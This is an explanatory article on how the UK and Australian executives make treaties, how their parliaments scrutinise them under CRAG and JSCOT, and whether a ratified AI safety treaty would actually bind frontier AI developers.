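# Treaty-making by the executive in the United Kingdom and Australia, and who can bind an AI developer to international safety commitments

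## What it means for a state or a company to be bound

A treaty is a written agreement between states, or between states and international organisations, that is binding under international law. In the United Kingdom and Australia, the executive has the power to make treaties. The executive is the government of the day, made up of ministers and the officials who act for them. Each country's parliament makes the statutes that people and companies must obey, but it does not have to vote in favour of a treaty before the government commits the country to it.

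Britain's treaty-making power comes from the royal prerogative, as The Constitution Society explains in *Parliamentary Scrutiny of Treaties*. The prerogative is a set of Crown powers that no statute created and that ministers now use. The Foreign Secretary is responsible for treaty-making even when another department negotiates, as one probably would for a treaty on artificial intelligence. In Australia, the power to make treaties is part of the executive power under the Constitution, and ministers also decide how to use it.

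A minister can commit the United Kingdom or Australia to a treaty by signing papers, but this may well change nothing for a frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. In both countries, a treaty leaves domestic law as it was until legislation changes it, so a government can owe other states a duty to control its developers without the developers having any new duties themselves.

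Governments have begun to discuss such treaties seriously. In September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). On 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). A week later, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). If these proposals lead to an agreement, people will say that countries or companies are "bound" by it, a word with at least three meanings.

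### Three senses of "bound"

A state is bound under international law when its executive has consented to a treaty and the treaty is in force. Leaving a treaty is harder than joining one, and the rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty about how states make, keep and leave other treaties. A party may leave in whatever way the treaty allows, or at any time if all the other parties agree. If the treaty has no provision for leaving, Article 56 bars withdrawal unless the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Even then, the departing state must give at least twelve months' notice. Under a state's domestic rules, the executive can decide to withdraw just as it can decide to join. In Australia, the Federal Executive Council, the body through which ministers formally advise the Governor-General, must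 approve both, according to *Australia's treaty-making process* by the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT).

A state that breaks a treaty answers to other states. Under the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which the UN's International Law Commission drew up, a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits. It must keep performing the obligation it broke, stop the wrongful conduct, and make reparation. An injured state may also take countermeasures, which in the UN General Assembly's text of the articles (2001) means temporarily suspending an obligation it owes the wrongdoer in order to induce compliance.

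Article 60 of the Vienna Convention also lets the other parties respond to a material breach, which means repudiating the treaty without lawful grounds or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. By unanimous agreement, they may suspend or end a multilateral treaty. A single party may suspend it for itself alone if the treaty is of a kind where one breach radically changes every party's position. A treaty limiting the training of frontier models would arguably be of that kind, since each party's restraint makes sense mainly if the others hold back too. The risk of suspension or termination gives the parties a strong reason to comply, but one serious breach could also end the arrangement. These rules operate between governments and do not give a foreign state or a member of the public a claim against the developer whose conduct caused the breach.

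A company is bound under domestic law, whether or not it agrees, when a legislature has passed a statute that applies to it, or when ministers or a regulator have made rules under such a statute. Parliament can amend or repeal the statute, and whoever made the rules can usually revoke them. The company can only lobby, litigate or try to arrange its business so that the law no longer applies to it. The legislature chooses the consequences of a breach, such as a fine, an order to withdraw a product, a criminal prosecution or a right for injured people to sue. If the statute contains a duty but no means of enforcing it, the duty may have little effect in practice.

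A company's commitment may also rest only on its own word. A developer can publish a safety promise, alone or with others, as a group of them did at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and can later rewrite it. If it breaks the promise, it may lose the trust of customers, staff or ministers, and governments may become keener to legislate, but no court will order it to keep a promise merely because it made one. If the developer puts the promise in a contract, or a regulator treats a false safety claim as misleading conduct, the company is bound by the contract or the consumer statute rather than by the promise itself.

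Governments also make promises that are not legally binding. The UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of international agreements*, a procedural guide for members, describes memorandums of understanding between states as political rather than legal commitments, but adds that they can be significant and involve money. A minister who signs one commits the government in the everyday sense but creates no treaty obligation for the state.

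### From negotiation to entry into force

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties has governed how states make treaties since 27 January 1980 and has 119 parties, including the UK and Australia. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written international agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". Whether a document is headed "declaration" or "agreement" therefore does not determine whether it is a treaty. The Convention covers only treaties between states, though under Article 3 its rules still apply between states when an international organisation has also joined their agreement. The definition does not include companies, so a developer may advise on an AI treaty or lobby against it, but would not be a party.

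To negotiate a treaty, each state needs a representative. Under Article 7, that person normally produces "full powers", a document from the competent authority naming them as the state's representative. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can represent the state by virtue of their office, without this document. In Australia, according to DFAT, anyone else who is to sign needs an instrument of full powers from the Minister for Foreign Affairs. After negotiating the text, the states adopt it. Adoption requires the consent of all the participating states or, at an international conference, a two-thirds vote of those present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Adoption settles the wording but does not oblige any state to join the treaty, even if it voted for the text.

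Signing a treaty is sometimes enough to bind a state, if the treaty provides for that or the negotiators otherwise agreed to it. Large multilateral treaties more often make signature subject to ratification, so that signing approves the text and signals an intention to join. Even then, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that had signed a treaty requiring safety tests would not yet have to require any, but it might breach this duty if it did something that made the testing scheme impossible to operate later.

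Under the Convention, ratification is the act by which a state establishes internationally its consent to be bound by a treaty. The government typically does this by depositing a formal instrument with the treaty's depositary, the state or organisation that keeps the original text and the records. People often use "ratification" to mean a vote in parliament, but that is a separate domestic step, which some countries require first. A state that never signed can sometimes join by accession, which has the same effect as ratification.

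A state that has ratified a treaty may still have to wait for it to enter into force, which happens in the manner and on the date that the treaty provides. If the treaty has no rule on this, Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires the consent of every state that negotiated it. Once the treaty is in force, it binds its parties under Article 26, and they must perform it in good faith.

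The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence shows that a state can sign a treaty long before it is bound to carry it out. The Council of Europe (2026), a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, describes it as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories and one ratification, that of the European Union on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The UK had signed on 5 September 2024 but not ratified, and Australia had not signed. The treaty enters into force a little over three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so at least three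 of the four ratifications still needed had to come from member states. The UK therefore had only the limited duty in Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, Australia had no duty, and no one was yet obliged to do what the treaty requires.

### Why a state cannot plead its own constitution

Once a treaty is in force for a state, Article 27 bars the state from invoking its internal law to justify a failure to perform. This matters in a country where the executive makes treaties and the legislature makes law. Suppose a government ratifies a treaty that requires it to make developers test their models, and its parliament then refuses to pass the necessary bill. The developers owe nothing under the treaty, but the state is in breach and cannot use the parliament's refusal as an excuse. The UK and Australia both try to avoid this by legislating early. British practice, according to UK Parliament,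 is to have the legislation in place before ratification, although that does not always happen. In Australia, according to DFAT, both Houses must pass any necessary changes to the law before the treaty enters into force for the country.

Article 46 provides one narrow exception. A state may argue that its consent is invalid because its representatives broke an internal rule on the power to conclude treaties. The rule must be of fundamental importance, and the violation must be "manifest", which means objectively evident to any state acting normally and in good faith.

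Nigeria made a similar argument before the International Court of Justice (2002) in a boundary dispute with Cameroon. The two countries' heads of state had signed the Maroua Declaration on 1 June 1975, which extended their maritime boundary. Nigeria argued that its constitution at the time required its Supreme Military Council's approval, that the Council had never ratified the declaration, and that Cameroon knew or should have known that the Nigerian leader could not act alone.

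The Court upheld the boundary. It held that the declaration was a treaty, despite its title, and that it had entered into force on signature. It accepted that rules about who may sign treaties are of fundamental importance, but held that a limit on a head of state's authority is not manifest unless the state has at least properly publicised it, especially since other states are entitled to treat a head of state as speaking for the country. States have no general duty to keep track of each other's constitutions. Nigeria's conduct also weakened its case, because it had joined in correcting the text in July 1975 and did not claim to have contested the declaration before 1977.

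A British government making the same plea would probably fail. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 (CRAG) requires ministers to lay most treaties before Parliament before ratifying them, and because the Act is public, the UK could say that it had publicised the limit. But CRAG also lets a minister ratify without laying the treaty in exceptional cases, and a foreign government receiving the instrument would have trouble telling a lawful exception from a breach. Other states can generally treat a ratification by the Foreign Secretary as valid.

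### Where the treaty stops

International law therefore holds a state to its treaties almost regardless of its constitution, but a treaty does not necessarily bind anyone inside the state. The UK and Australia are both dualist, meaning that a treaty creates no rights or duties in domestic law until legislation gives it that effect. Courts in both countries have repeatedly confirmed this rule. According to a briefing paper from the Centre for Inclusive Trade Policy (CITP), people often use dualism to justify the absence of a parliamentary vote on British treaties. They reason that Parliament can safely leave treaties to ministers because ministers cannot use a treaty to change the law without Parliament's approval.

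Some other systems let treaties apply directly. The Dutch constitution gives effect to published treaty provisions whose content can bind everyone. In the United States, the Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, and courts apply some of them, which they call self-executing, without further legislation. Legislators in such systems tend to have a say earlier. The US Senate must consent by a two-thirds majority to a treaty in the American constitutional sense, and the Dutch parliament must normally approve one.

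For AI the contrast may matter less than it seems, because direct application has no effect on a company unless the treaty contains a rule that a court could apply to it. The Council of Europe convention obliges its parties to address the risks that private actors create, but leaves them a good deal of choice about how. The Dutch Treaty Database records the EU's declaration that it will apply the convention's principles to private actors through its own legislation, the AI Act. The treaty would therefore affect a developer selling a model in Europe, if at all, through the requirements of that Act.

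Developers have so far made most of the specific safety commitments about frontier models, in joint pledges such as Seoul's and in policies that each company publishes. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission were still calling for mandatory testing of frontier AI. They would have had little reason to do so if treaties or statutes already required it everywhere. Anyone who confuses the three senses of "bound" may therefore mistake a developer's promise for law, or assume that a minister's signature has put the developer under a duty.

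## The United Kingdom: ministers make treaties and Parliament can delay them

Under CRAG, a British government that has put a treaty before Parliament must normally wait 21 sitting days before ratifying it, and longer if the House of Commons objects. The Act limits the royal prerogative less than it appears to, because ministers also control most of the time in which the Commons could object.

### From the Ponsonby rule to an Act of Parliament

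For most of the twentieth century, Parliament saw treaties before ratification only because governments had promised to show them. On 1 April 1924, Arthur Ponsonby, a junior minister in the first Labour government, told the Commons that the government would lay treaties before the House for 21 days after signature. He also promised that if the Opposition or another party formally asked for a debate, "time will be found for the discussion of the Treaty in question". Lord Callanan, a Conservative spokesman, quoted that promise in a House of Lords debate on 16 March 2026, transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)* (2026). Ponsonby's undertakings became known as the Ponsonby rule. The rule was a constitutional convention, which governments treat as binding but courts do not enforce.

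Britain stopped relying on this convention alone on 11 November 2010, when Part 2 of the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* came into force. The substance changed little. Hestermeyer and Horne (2024), in *Treaty Scrutiny*, trace the present system back to the scheme of 1924, and the 21-day period comes directly from Ponsonby. But ministers now have a legal duty to lay treaties before Parliament, and a vote against a treaty, which had only political force under the convention, now has legal consequences.

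CRAG does not include Ponsonby's promise to find time for a debate, so debates still depend on ministers keeping their word. In January 2010, before CRAG became law, the Europe minister, Chris Bryant, assured MPs that the government would arrange a debate if they sought one, and that "the Commons would always have the right of veto".

### What sections 20 to 25 require

Part 2 covers only treaties that need ratification, a term that section 25 extends to accession and to a formal notice that domestic procedures are complete. If an agreement binds the UK as soon as a minister signs it, Parliament has no right under CRAG to see it first. CRAG also does not cover non-binding instruments, or the rules and decisions that a body makes under an existing treaty, unless they amend or replace the treaty. An AI treaty might well leave technical matters, such as which models need testing, to such decisions,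 and Parliament would then have no vote on them under CRAG.

Under the main procedure, in section 20, a minister lays a copy of the treaty before Parliament and publishes it. Under section 24, the minister must also provide an explanatory memorandum describing the treaty's provisions and the government's reasons for wanting to ratify it. From the next sitting day, each House has 21 sitting days to resolve that the government should not ratify. A day counts only if both Houses sit, so the period usually lasts more than a month and can last much longer if it runs into a recess. If neither House objects, the minister may ratify. Parliament does not have to debate or approve the treaty.

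If the Lords object and the Commons does not, the minister can lay a statement explaining why the treaty should be ratified anyway, and the government can then ratify it without waiting any longer. If the Commons objects, whether or not the Lords do too, the minister must lay the same kind of statement and then wait another 21 sitting days, during which only the Commons can object again. If it does, the minister may lay another statement and start another 21 days. The Act does not limit the number of rounds, so a majority of MPs could delay a treaty for as long as it kept voting against it, but could never reject it permanently.

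Section 21 lets a minister extend the first 21-day period by up to 21 sitting days at a time, as often as the minister chooses, by laying a statement before the period runs out. Neither House can extend the period.

Under section 22, the government can also ratify a treaty without the waiting period if a minister believes the case is exceptional. The minister must lay the treaty and an explanation before Parliament, either before ratification or as soon as practicable afterwards. The Act does not define an exceptional case. According to a procedural note by UK Parliament, the only restriction is that a minister cannot use section 22 once either House has resolved against the treaty. The one firm legal effect of a Lords vote against a treaty is therefore to prevent ministers from using section 22.

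Section 23 excludes only a few kinds of treaty from section 20: certain tax treaties, such as those on double taxation; treaties that the governments of British overseas territories, the Channel Islands or the Isle of Man make with the UK's authority; and treaties that ministers presented to Parliament before section 20 came into force. Parliament also passed Acts in 2020 that disapplied section 20 for the agreements on leaving the European Union and on the future relationship with it. An AI safety treaty that needed ratification would fit none of these exclusions. In the March 2026 debate, Lord Hannay, a member of the Lords committee that examines treaties, complained that the government used CRAG for bilateral agreements but not for multilateral ones. Baroness Chapman, the Foreign Office minister, replied in a letter of 11 May that the Act applies equally to both if they are subject to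 ratification (Chapman, 2026).

### Why MPs have never used their power to delay

The Commons has never resolved against a treaty under CRAG, as The Constitution Society points out. To do so, it needs a motion and time to vote on it. An MP who opposes ratification can table an early day motion known as a "prayer", but the government does not have to make time for it within the 21 days, according to UK Parliament. A prayer from the official Opposition is more likely to be debated, and the Opposition can use one of its own days for the debate. A backbencher's prayer is unlikely to be debated unless many other MPs sign it.

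Governments once indicated that they would make time if a select committee asked for a vote, but in early 2024 the Conservative government twice declined. The Home Affairs Committee asked in January for a debate on the asylum treaty with Rwanda, and the Business and Trade Committee asked in February for one on the UK's accession to the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement. Ministers told both committees that debates on the implementing legislation would be enough. The Press and Journal reported that the Department for Business and Trade also said MPs could already resolve against ratification if they wanted to, and that guaranteed debates would undermine the royal prerogative and remove flexibility. The first point is unconvincing because the government had just refused the time for such a resolution.

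Control of the timetable is probably not the whole explanation, because most governments have a majority in the Commons and most treaties would still go through if debates were guaranteed. Denying time matters most when the majority is thin or a treaty divides the governing party, because the government might then lose a vote. Callanan told the Lords that without a debate the Commons' powers under section 20 are "in essence, worthless". This is slightly overstated, because the Opposition has its own days for debate, but the government has a good deal of say over when those fall, and 21 sitting days can pass without one.

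### Rwanda, Chagos and the Macolin Convention

The House of Lords has objected to a treaty once. In December 2023, the UK signed an agreement to send some asylum seekers to Rwanda, replacing an earlier non-binding arrangement. On 22 January 2024, peers voted by 214 to 171 that the government should not ratify it until further safeguards were in place. The government did not ratify until April, when Parliament passed the legislation that the scheme needed. The government then laid the statement overriding the Lords and ratified the agreement on the same day. The three-month delay is therefore poor evidence of how strong CRAG is, because ministers could have laid their statement in January but were waiting for an Act of Parliament.

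Neither House objected to the agreement on the Chagos Archipelago that the UK signed with Mauritius on 22 May 2025. It would transfer sovereignty over the islands to Mauritius while letting Britain keep the military base on Diego Garcia. The Lords International Agreements Committee, which since 2020 has been the only body in Parliament devoted to examining treaties, had just over three weeks to report on it. The committee asked for more time, and the government refused. Emily Thornberry, who chairs the Commons Foreign Affairs Committee, and Lord Goldsmith, who then chaired the Lords committee, criticised the refusal in PoliticsHome's *Our Parliament has little influence over UK treaties*. They pointed out that ministers had no immediate need to ratify and had accepted that public interest was high.

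The Opposition also asked for a Commons debate on a motion that MPs could vote on, and the government refused that too. The Lords did hold a debate, and peers rejected a Conservative motion against ratification on 30 June 2025. Callanan later argued that refusing the Commons debate broke Ponsonby's promise, and asked Chapman whether the government still considered itself bound by the rule. She replied that she did not know why the debate had not happened. The Opposition could still fight the implementing bill after the waiting period ended, and Callanan indicated in March 2026 that it was doing so.

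In 2026 the government was more accommodating over the Macolin Convention, a Council of Europe treaty against match-fixing and other manipulation of sport. It laid the treaty on 4 June, which gave Parliament until 13 July. Lord Johnson of Lainston, who now chaired the Lords committee, wrote on 17 June to ask for 15 more sitting days so that the committee could take oral evidence and leave time for a debate (Johnson (2026), in *Council of Europe Convention on the Manipulation of Sports Competitions [MS No.7/2026]*). The government agreed on 30 June, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Statement to Parliament regarding the Council of Europe Convention on the Manipulation* (2026).

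Those 15 sitting days moved the deadline to 13 October, because Parliament sits on few days between mid-July and then. A short extension can therefore delay a government by three months, which helps to explain why ministers are reluctant to grant one. However, the UK had already taken seven and a half years to lay this treaty before Parliament after signing it on 6 December 2018. CRAG sets no deadline for laying a signed treaty, so the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the UK signed in 2024, could wait as long.

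The government had earlier granted an extension for its 100-year partnership treaty with Ukraine to allow a debate. Judging by these few examples, ministers seem more willing to allow extra time for treaties with broad support than for those the Opposition wants to stop. A treaty limiting frontier AI could fall into either group, depending on how the parties viewed its costs to British companies.

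### The committee's case and the government's reply

The International Agreements Committee published a report on the whole system on 11 September 2025, calling CRAG "a weak and insufficient mechanism" for holding the government to account. According to its news release, reposted as Wired-Gov's *Treaty scrutiny in Westminster* (2025), the committee wanted extensions on request, earlier information and better explanatory memorandums in the short term, and a law requiring Parliament's consent to significant treaties in the longer term. In its response on 3 December 2025, the government accepted many of the practical suggestions but denied that there was a strong case for fundamental reform, saying that CRAG "strikes a careful balance" between the executive and Parliament.

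The committee is right that Parliament has too little time to examine important treaties. Goldsmith conceded in the March debate that most treaties are routine and need no detailed examination, but Hannay said that the committee had recently had to report on one agreement without taking any evidence. Ministers have accepted that 21 sitting days can be too few. Since Brexit they have given Parliament the text of each new free trade agreement well before the 21 days begin, so that a committee typically has three or four months. Goldsmith (2025), in *Treaty scrutiny*, calls it unjustifiable to deny the same treatment to other treaties with equally significant effects, and the government has not given a good reason for limiting it to trade agreements. Under this practice, an AI safety treaty would not get the extra time.

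The committee and the government disagree less about extensions than the tone of the debate implied. The committee proposed that ministers should normally grant it one extension of up to 21 days if it gave reasons, unless there were compelling operational grounds to refuse. In a letter of May 2026, Chapman rejected any presumption in favour of an extension, but promised to give "appropriate weight" to the committee's requests and to explain each refusal. Under both schemes, the committee argues its case and the minister decides. But under the government's scheme, a minister could refuse for political reasons as long as the minister could put those reasons in writing.

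The arguments for and against a compulsory vote are more evenly balanced. Chapman said such a vote would limit the government's flexibility in negotiations, and that the present system lets the UK speak with a single voice and act nimbly. The Conservative front bench agreed with her that there was no strong case for fundamental reform. Their position has some merit, because if Parliament could reject a signed treaty, other governments would have to treat every British signature as provisional, as they already do with American ones.

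Goldsmith and Lord Kerr, a former member of the committee, replied that the risk of rejection can help negotiators, who can refuse a demand by saying that Parliament would never accept it. That is plausible for a trade deal, where the parties bargain over concessions, but less obviously true of a safety treaty, where Britain would be trying to persuade others that it would keep to the rules. In any case, the need for flexibility is a poor reason to deny the committee more time, because section 22 already lets ministers act first in an emergency.

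Kerr also disputed that CRAG struck the right balance. When Parliament passed it in 2010, the UK was in the European Union. A committee could call British ministers to appear before they voted in Brussels on a treaty negotiation, and the European Parliament had to consent to the EU's trade agreements. Those checks disappeared after Brexit but CRAG stayed the same, so Kerr said that if the balance was right in 2010, it must be wrong now.

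Thornberry and Goldsmith cite evidence that the constitutions of 148 countries require parliament to approve at least some treaties. Chapman countered that the UK Parliament has as long to examine a treaty as Canada's and longer than those of Australia and New Zealand. Both claims can be true, because the committee was counting countries whose parliaments must approve treaties, while Chapman was comparing the time allowed in a few British-style parliaments. The committee's figure weakens the old argument that a dualist country doesn't need a vote on treaties, since many dualist countries hold one anyway, but it doesn't prove that Britain should change.

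The government's remaining argument is that Parliament gets its say when it considers the laws that implement a treaty. This is a weak general defence because many treaties need no new law. The Public Law Project's *Treaty scrutiny system isn't enough says committee* reports that more than half of 35 recent treaties had no implementing legislation. Where legislation is necessary, it may cover only part of the treaty, and ministers can sometimes make it themselves as regulations, which Parliament examines less closely. The government's European Partnership Bill, for example, would let ministers implement certain treaties with the EU this way. Chapman conceded in the debate that implementing legislation is not a substitute for examining the treaty.

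The argument is stronger, however, for a treaty on frontier AI. Ministers could not put new duties on developers just by ratifying it, so unless they already had suitable powers they would need a bill, which both Houses could amend. But Parliament would still be acting after the treaty's terms were settled, so it could change how Britain carried out the treaty but not what the treaty required. If ministers had already ratified, rejecting the bill could leave the country in breach.

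Lord Lilley, a Conservative peer, thought that the committee was itself starting too late. He said that Parliament can only accept or reject a treaty once the text is final, so it should debate the government's negotiating aims at the start. He complained that he knew more about the EU's aims in its current talks with Britain than about his own government's, because the EU often publishes its negotiating mandates. Goldsmith agreed that the idea had merit. Early debate would suit an AI treaty, since the choices that matter most to developers, such as which models to cover and who inspects them, would be hard to reopen after dozens of governments had agreed on them.

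### Changes since the report

Parliament has not reformed Part 2 of CRAG since the committee reported. In the March debate, Chapman ruled out legislation for the time being. She said she would think further about the balance between ministers and Parliament but could not commit to changing it. She offered changes in working practice instead. The Foreign Office would tell the committee more clearly which treaties were coming, and would revise the template for explanatory memorandums so that they set out the national interest in joining a treaty. New guidance would encourage departments to share the text of important treaties soon after signature.

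That guidance was still under review on 11 September 2026, exactly a year after the committee's report. In an answer recorded in UK Parliament's *Treaties* (2026), a minister promised to publish it "in due course". The European Partnership Bill relies on the existing procedure. An agreement with the EU would count as a "partnership treaty" under the bill only once it had met the requirements of CRAG. Under those requirements, the Commons can still object only if it can find time to do so.

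## Australia: the government makes treaties and a committee examines them

Australia has no statute like CRAG. As a matter of policy, its government presents most treaties to Parliament before ratifying them. The Joint Standing Committee on Treaties (JSCOT), whose members come from both Houses, then takes evidence in public and advises whether to ratify. The government can ratify against that advice. Parliament has more power over a treaty that needs new legislation, because the Senate can reject the legislation and governments seldom have a Senate majority.

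### How the treaty power came to rest in section 61

When the Australian colonies federated in 1901 to form the Commonwealth of Australia, Britain still made treaties on their behalf. An 1891 draft of the Constitution gave the federal Parliament power over "external affairs and treaties" and made the Commonwealth's treaties binding on the courts and people of every state. The upper house of New South Wales objected that only the British Crown could make treaties, and the delegates struck out both references to treaties in 1897 and 1898 with little debate, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Treaties and the Commonwealth Constitution*. George Reid, who supported the change, thought such words suited the American constitution better than a colony's. If the references had survived, some treaties might now bind Australian companies directly, as some do in the United States.

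Section 61 of the Constitution gives the executive power of the Commonwealth to the Crown and lets the Governor-General exercise it, but does not mention treaties. In 1901 nobody took this power to include making treaties, but Britain gradually gave up control of its dominions' foreign policy. Australia joined the League of Nations in 1919, and in 1923 an Imperial Conference recognised that each government in the Empire could make treaties with foreign powers. A royal commission observed in 1929 that Australia had the right to make political treaties but had not yet used it. The constitutional scholar George Winterton argued that once the Crown acted for Australia only on the advice of Australian ministers, there was no reason to read section 61 narrowly. The High Court has since settled that the section includes the treaty power.

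Nobody can date the transfer exactly, partly because Australia was slow to take up its independence. Anne Twomey, a constitutional lawyer, explains in *Foreign Relations in Australia* that Australian leaders preferred a common foreign policy for the Empire because they relied on British protection. When Britain declared war in 1939, the Australian Prime Minister, Robert Menzies, assumed that Australia was at war too.

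### "Trick or Treaty?" and the reforms of 1996

In 1961 the government promised to present treaties to Parliament ("table" them) at least 12 sitting days before committing Australia to them. The practice lapsed in the 1970s. By the early 1990s, governments were tabling treaties in bulk every six months, often after ratifying them, and the House of Representatives had no set opportunity to debate them. Many ministers also had little say, because between 1990 and 1994 fewer than a quarter of international agreements went to Cabinet before the Governor-General approved them.

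These details come from the Parliament of Australia's *Trick or Treaty?* (1995), the report of a Senate inquiry that received 157 submissions. The report estimated that Australia had about 920 treaties, but nobody was sure of the number, and its first recommendation was that the government should count them. The senators also rejected the argument that Parliament should stay out of treaty-making because this was the British tradition, pointing out that the British Parliament had passed an Act in 1978 limiting what ministers could ratify.

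The senators wanted the new system to be set out in legislation. One statute would require the government to table treaties at least 15 sitting days before joining them, with exceptions for urgent and sensitive cases. Another would create a joint committee on treaties, and the government would have to give it a statement of each treaty's likely effects.

A new government took office in March 1996 and adopted most of these ideas two months later, but not the legislation, so tabling became government policy. JSCOT exists by resolution of both Houses, which must reappoint it in each new Parliament. In 2022, for example, the House passed its resolution on 26 July and the Senate on 27 July. A minister who ratified a treaty without tabling it would therefore breach policy but not a statute like CRAG, and a future government could drop the practice as earlier ones dropped the promise of 1961. No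 government has done so in thirty years, probably partly because JSCOT's hearings have given businesses, unions and campaigners a reason to defend the system.

### From mandate to ratification

Under the present process, as DFAT describes it, a minister who wants to negotiate a treaty first needs a mandate from the Foreign Minister or Cabinet. During negotiations, officials consult other departments, the states and outside groups "as appropriate". Once the text is final, the lead minister seeks the agreement of the Foreign Minister, the Attorney-General and any other interested minister, and then the approval of the Executive Council. Departments should allow about eight weeks for this. Australia then signs the treaty, usually before Parliament has seen the text.

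After signature, the government tables the treaty with a National Interest Analysis, which explains why the government wants to join, what Australia would have to do, what joining would cost, how the government would carry out the treaty and whom it has consulted. The analysis also covers the treaty's economic, environmental, social and cultural effects. The department responsible for the treaty writes the analysis, so JSCOT starts from a document by officials who support the treaty. In 1997 JSCOT called the analysis of an economic agreement with Kazakhstan "seriously deficient". Neither the analysis nor the government's witnesses had mentioned that Telstra, an Australian telecommunications company, had lost control of an investment there.

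How long JSCOT has depends on the type of treaty. The Parliament of Australia divides them into three categories:

| Category | Treaties | Examination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major treaties of particular significance | Tabled for 20 joint sitting days |
| 2 | Other major treaties | Tabled for 15 joint sitting days |
| 3 | Minor changes, mostly technical amendments | Not tabled; JSCOT receives a short statement and may accept it without an inquiry |

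Under a government policy quoted by the Queensland Parliament, the 20-day period is for treaties "of major political, economic or social significance" that are likely to attract considerable public interest. A treaty on frontier AI would almost certainly qualify. A later amendment to one of its technical annexes might fall into the third category if the government judged that it would have little effect in Australia. The period is counted in joint sitting days, when both Houses sit, so DFAT tells departments to allow four to six months for this step.

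JSCOT advertises each inquiry into a major treaty and accepts submissions from anyone. It routinely questions officials at public hearings and may also invite people who have made submissions, so an AI developer or one of its critics could put its case on the record before ratification. JSCOT can take longer than the tabling period if a treaty needs more examination. It usually recommends ratification. In August 2024, for instance, it recommended four major treaty actions in a single report, including the UK's accession to the CPTPP.

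The government can skip the tabling period for an urgent or sensitive treaty. According to JSCOT's ten-year review of 2006, the Foreign Minister must certify that this is necessary, for example to protect commercial, strategic or foreign policy interests. When the Senate was considering such an exemption in 1995, officials cited an agreement on peacekeepers in Bougainville, which governments had negotiated and brought into force within days. The exemption could cover an AI agreement with national security implications, since the grounds are broad and the government decides whether a case meets them.

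The process does not cover non-binding instruments, such as memorandums of understanding. However, either House or a minister can refer any "international instrument" to JSCOT, even one that governments are still negotiating. The Senate could therefore vote to ask for an inquiry into a non-binding declaration on AI.

Any necessary legislation comes next, although governments have not always waited for it. The 1995 Senate inquiry found that Australia had ratified an International Labour Organization convention on dismissing workers before passing the law it required. For a multilateral treaty, the Executive Council must then approve the treaty again, this time for ratification, and the government deposits the instrument.

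JSCOT's advice does not bind the government. Ministers normally reply to a critical report and explain any disagreement, but they can ratify before replying. In June 1998, JSCOT advised the government to delay an investment agreement with Pakistan until Australia resumed the ministerial contacts it had suspended after Pakistan's nuclear tests. The agreement entered into force that October, but the government did not reply until June 2000.

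### How often governments have followed JSCOT's advice

JSCOT advised against seven treaties between 1996 and 2017, according to *Joint Standing Committee on Treaties* (Ducker 2017), the most detailed study of the committee's effect on governments.

| Treaty | JSCOT's objection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Economic agreement with Kazakhstan | 1997: Kazakhstan should first show good faith, especially by compensating Telstra | Government waited; JSCOT approved after a second inquiry; in force 2004 |
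| Multilateral Agreement on Investment | 1998: Australia should not sign without a thorough assessment of the national interest | Negotiations ended without a treaty |
| Investment agreement with Pakistan | 1998: ministerial contacts should resume first | In force 1998 |
| Tax agreement with the United States | 2002: benefits to Australia unproven | In force 2003 |
| Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture | 2004: Australia should not join "at this time" | JSCOT approved in 2012; government planned to ratify by the end of 2017 |
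| Nuclear agreement with Russia | 2008: Russia should first meet conditions on nuclear material | In force 2010 |
| Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement | 2012: government should first assess costs and benefits | Australia did not ratify |

Ducker counts five of these treaties as having gone ahead regardless. That slightly understates JSCOT's influence, because JSCOT had changed its mind about two of them after a second inquiry. Governments overrode a standing objection three times, over Pakistan, the United States and Russia. The two treaties that did not go ahead also failed internationally, so they are weak evidence that JSCOT can stop a government. The counterfeiting agreement is the better example of the two, because JSCOT's members opposed it across party lines, and the government agreed to most of their recommendations and never ratified it. But only Japan had ratified it by 2017, and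 Australia might well have dropped it anyway.

On five other occasions, JSCOT approved treaties subject to conditions, and in four of those cases the government did not implement the conditions. In 2015, JSCOT wanted India to meet several safeguards before Australia sold it any uranium. In its reply on 11 November, the government rejected any delay, and the agreement entered into force two days later. The exception was the Statute of the International Criminal Court, for which the government accepted nine recommendations, including changes to the implementing legislation.

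These numbers are small because JSCOT seldom objects. It reviewed about 365 treaty actions in its first ten years, many on routine subjects such as tax and civil aviation. Government members normally hold a majority on the committee, and its two reports on the torture protocol each matched the position of the government of the day. A count of objections also does not measure how often officials improved or abandoned a treaty because they expected hard questions at a hearing.

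As another test, Ducker looked at 69 treaties that JSCOT had examined but that were not in force for Australia in November 2017. Parliament was the reason in only one case, an extradition treaty with China. JSCOT had recommended ratification in December 2016, although many of its members had doubts and the Labor members dissented. The government had to make regulations to carry out the treaty, and either House could disallow them. In March 2017 a senator moved to disallow the regulations, Labor refused its support, and some government backbenchers looked ready to rebel. The government withdrew the regulations a week later.

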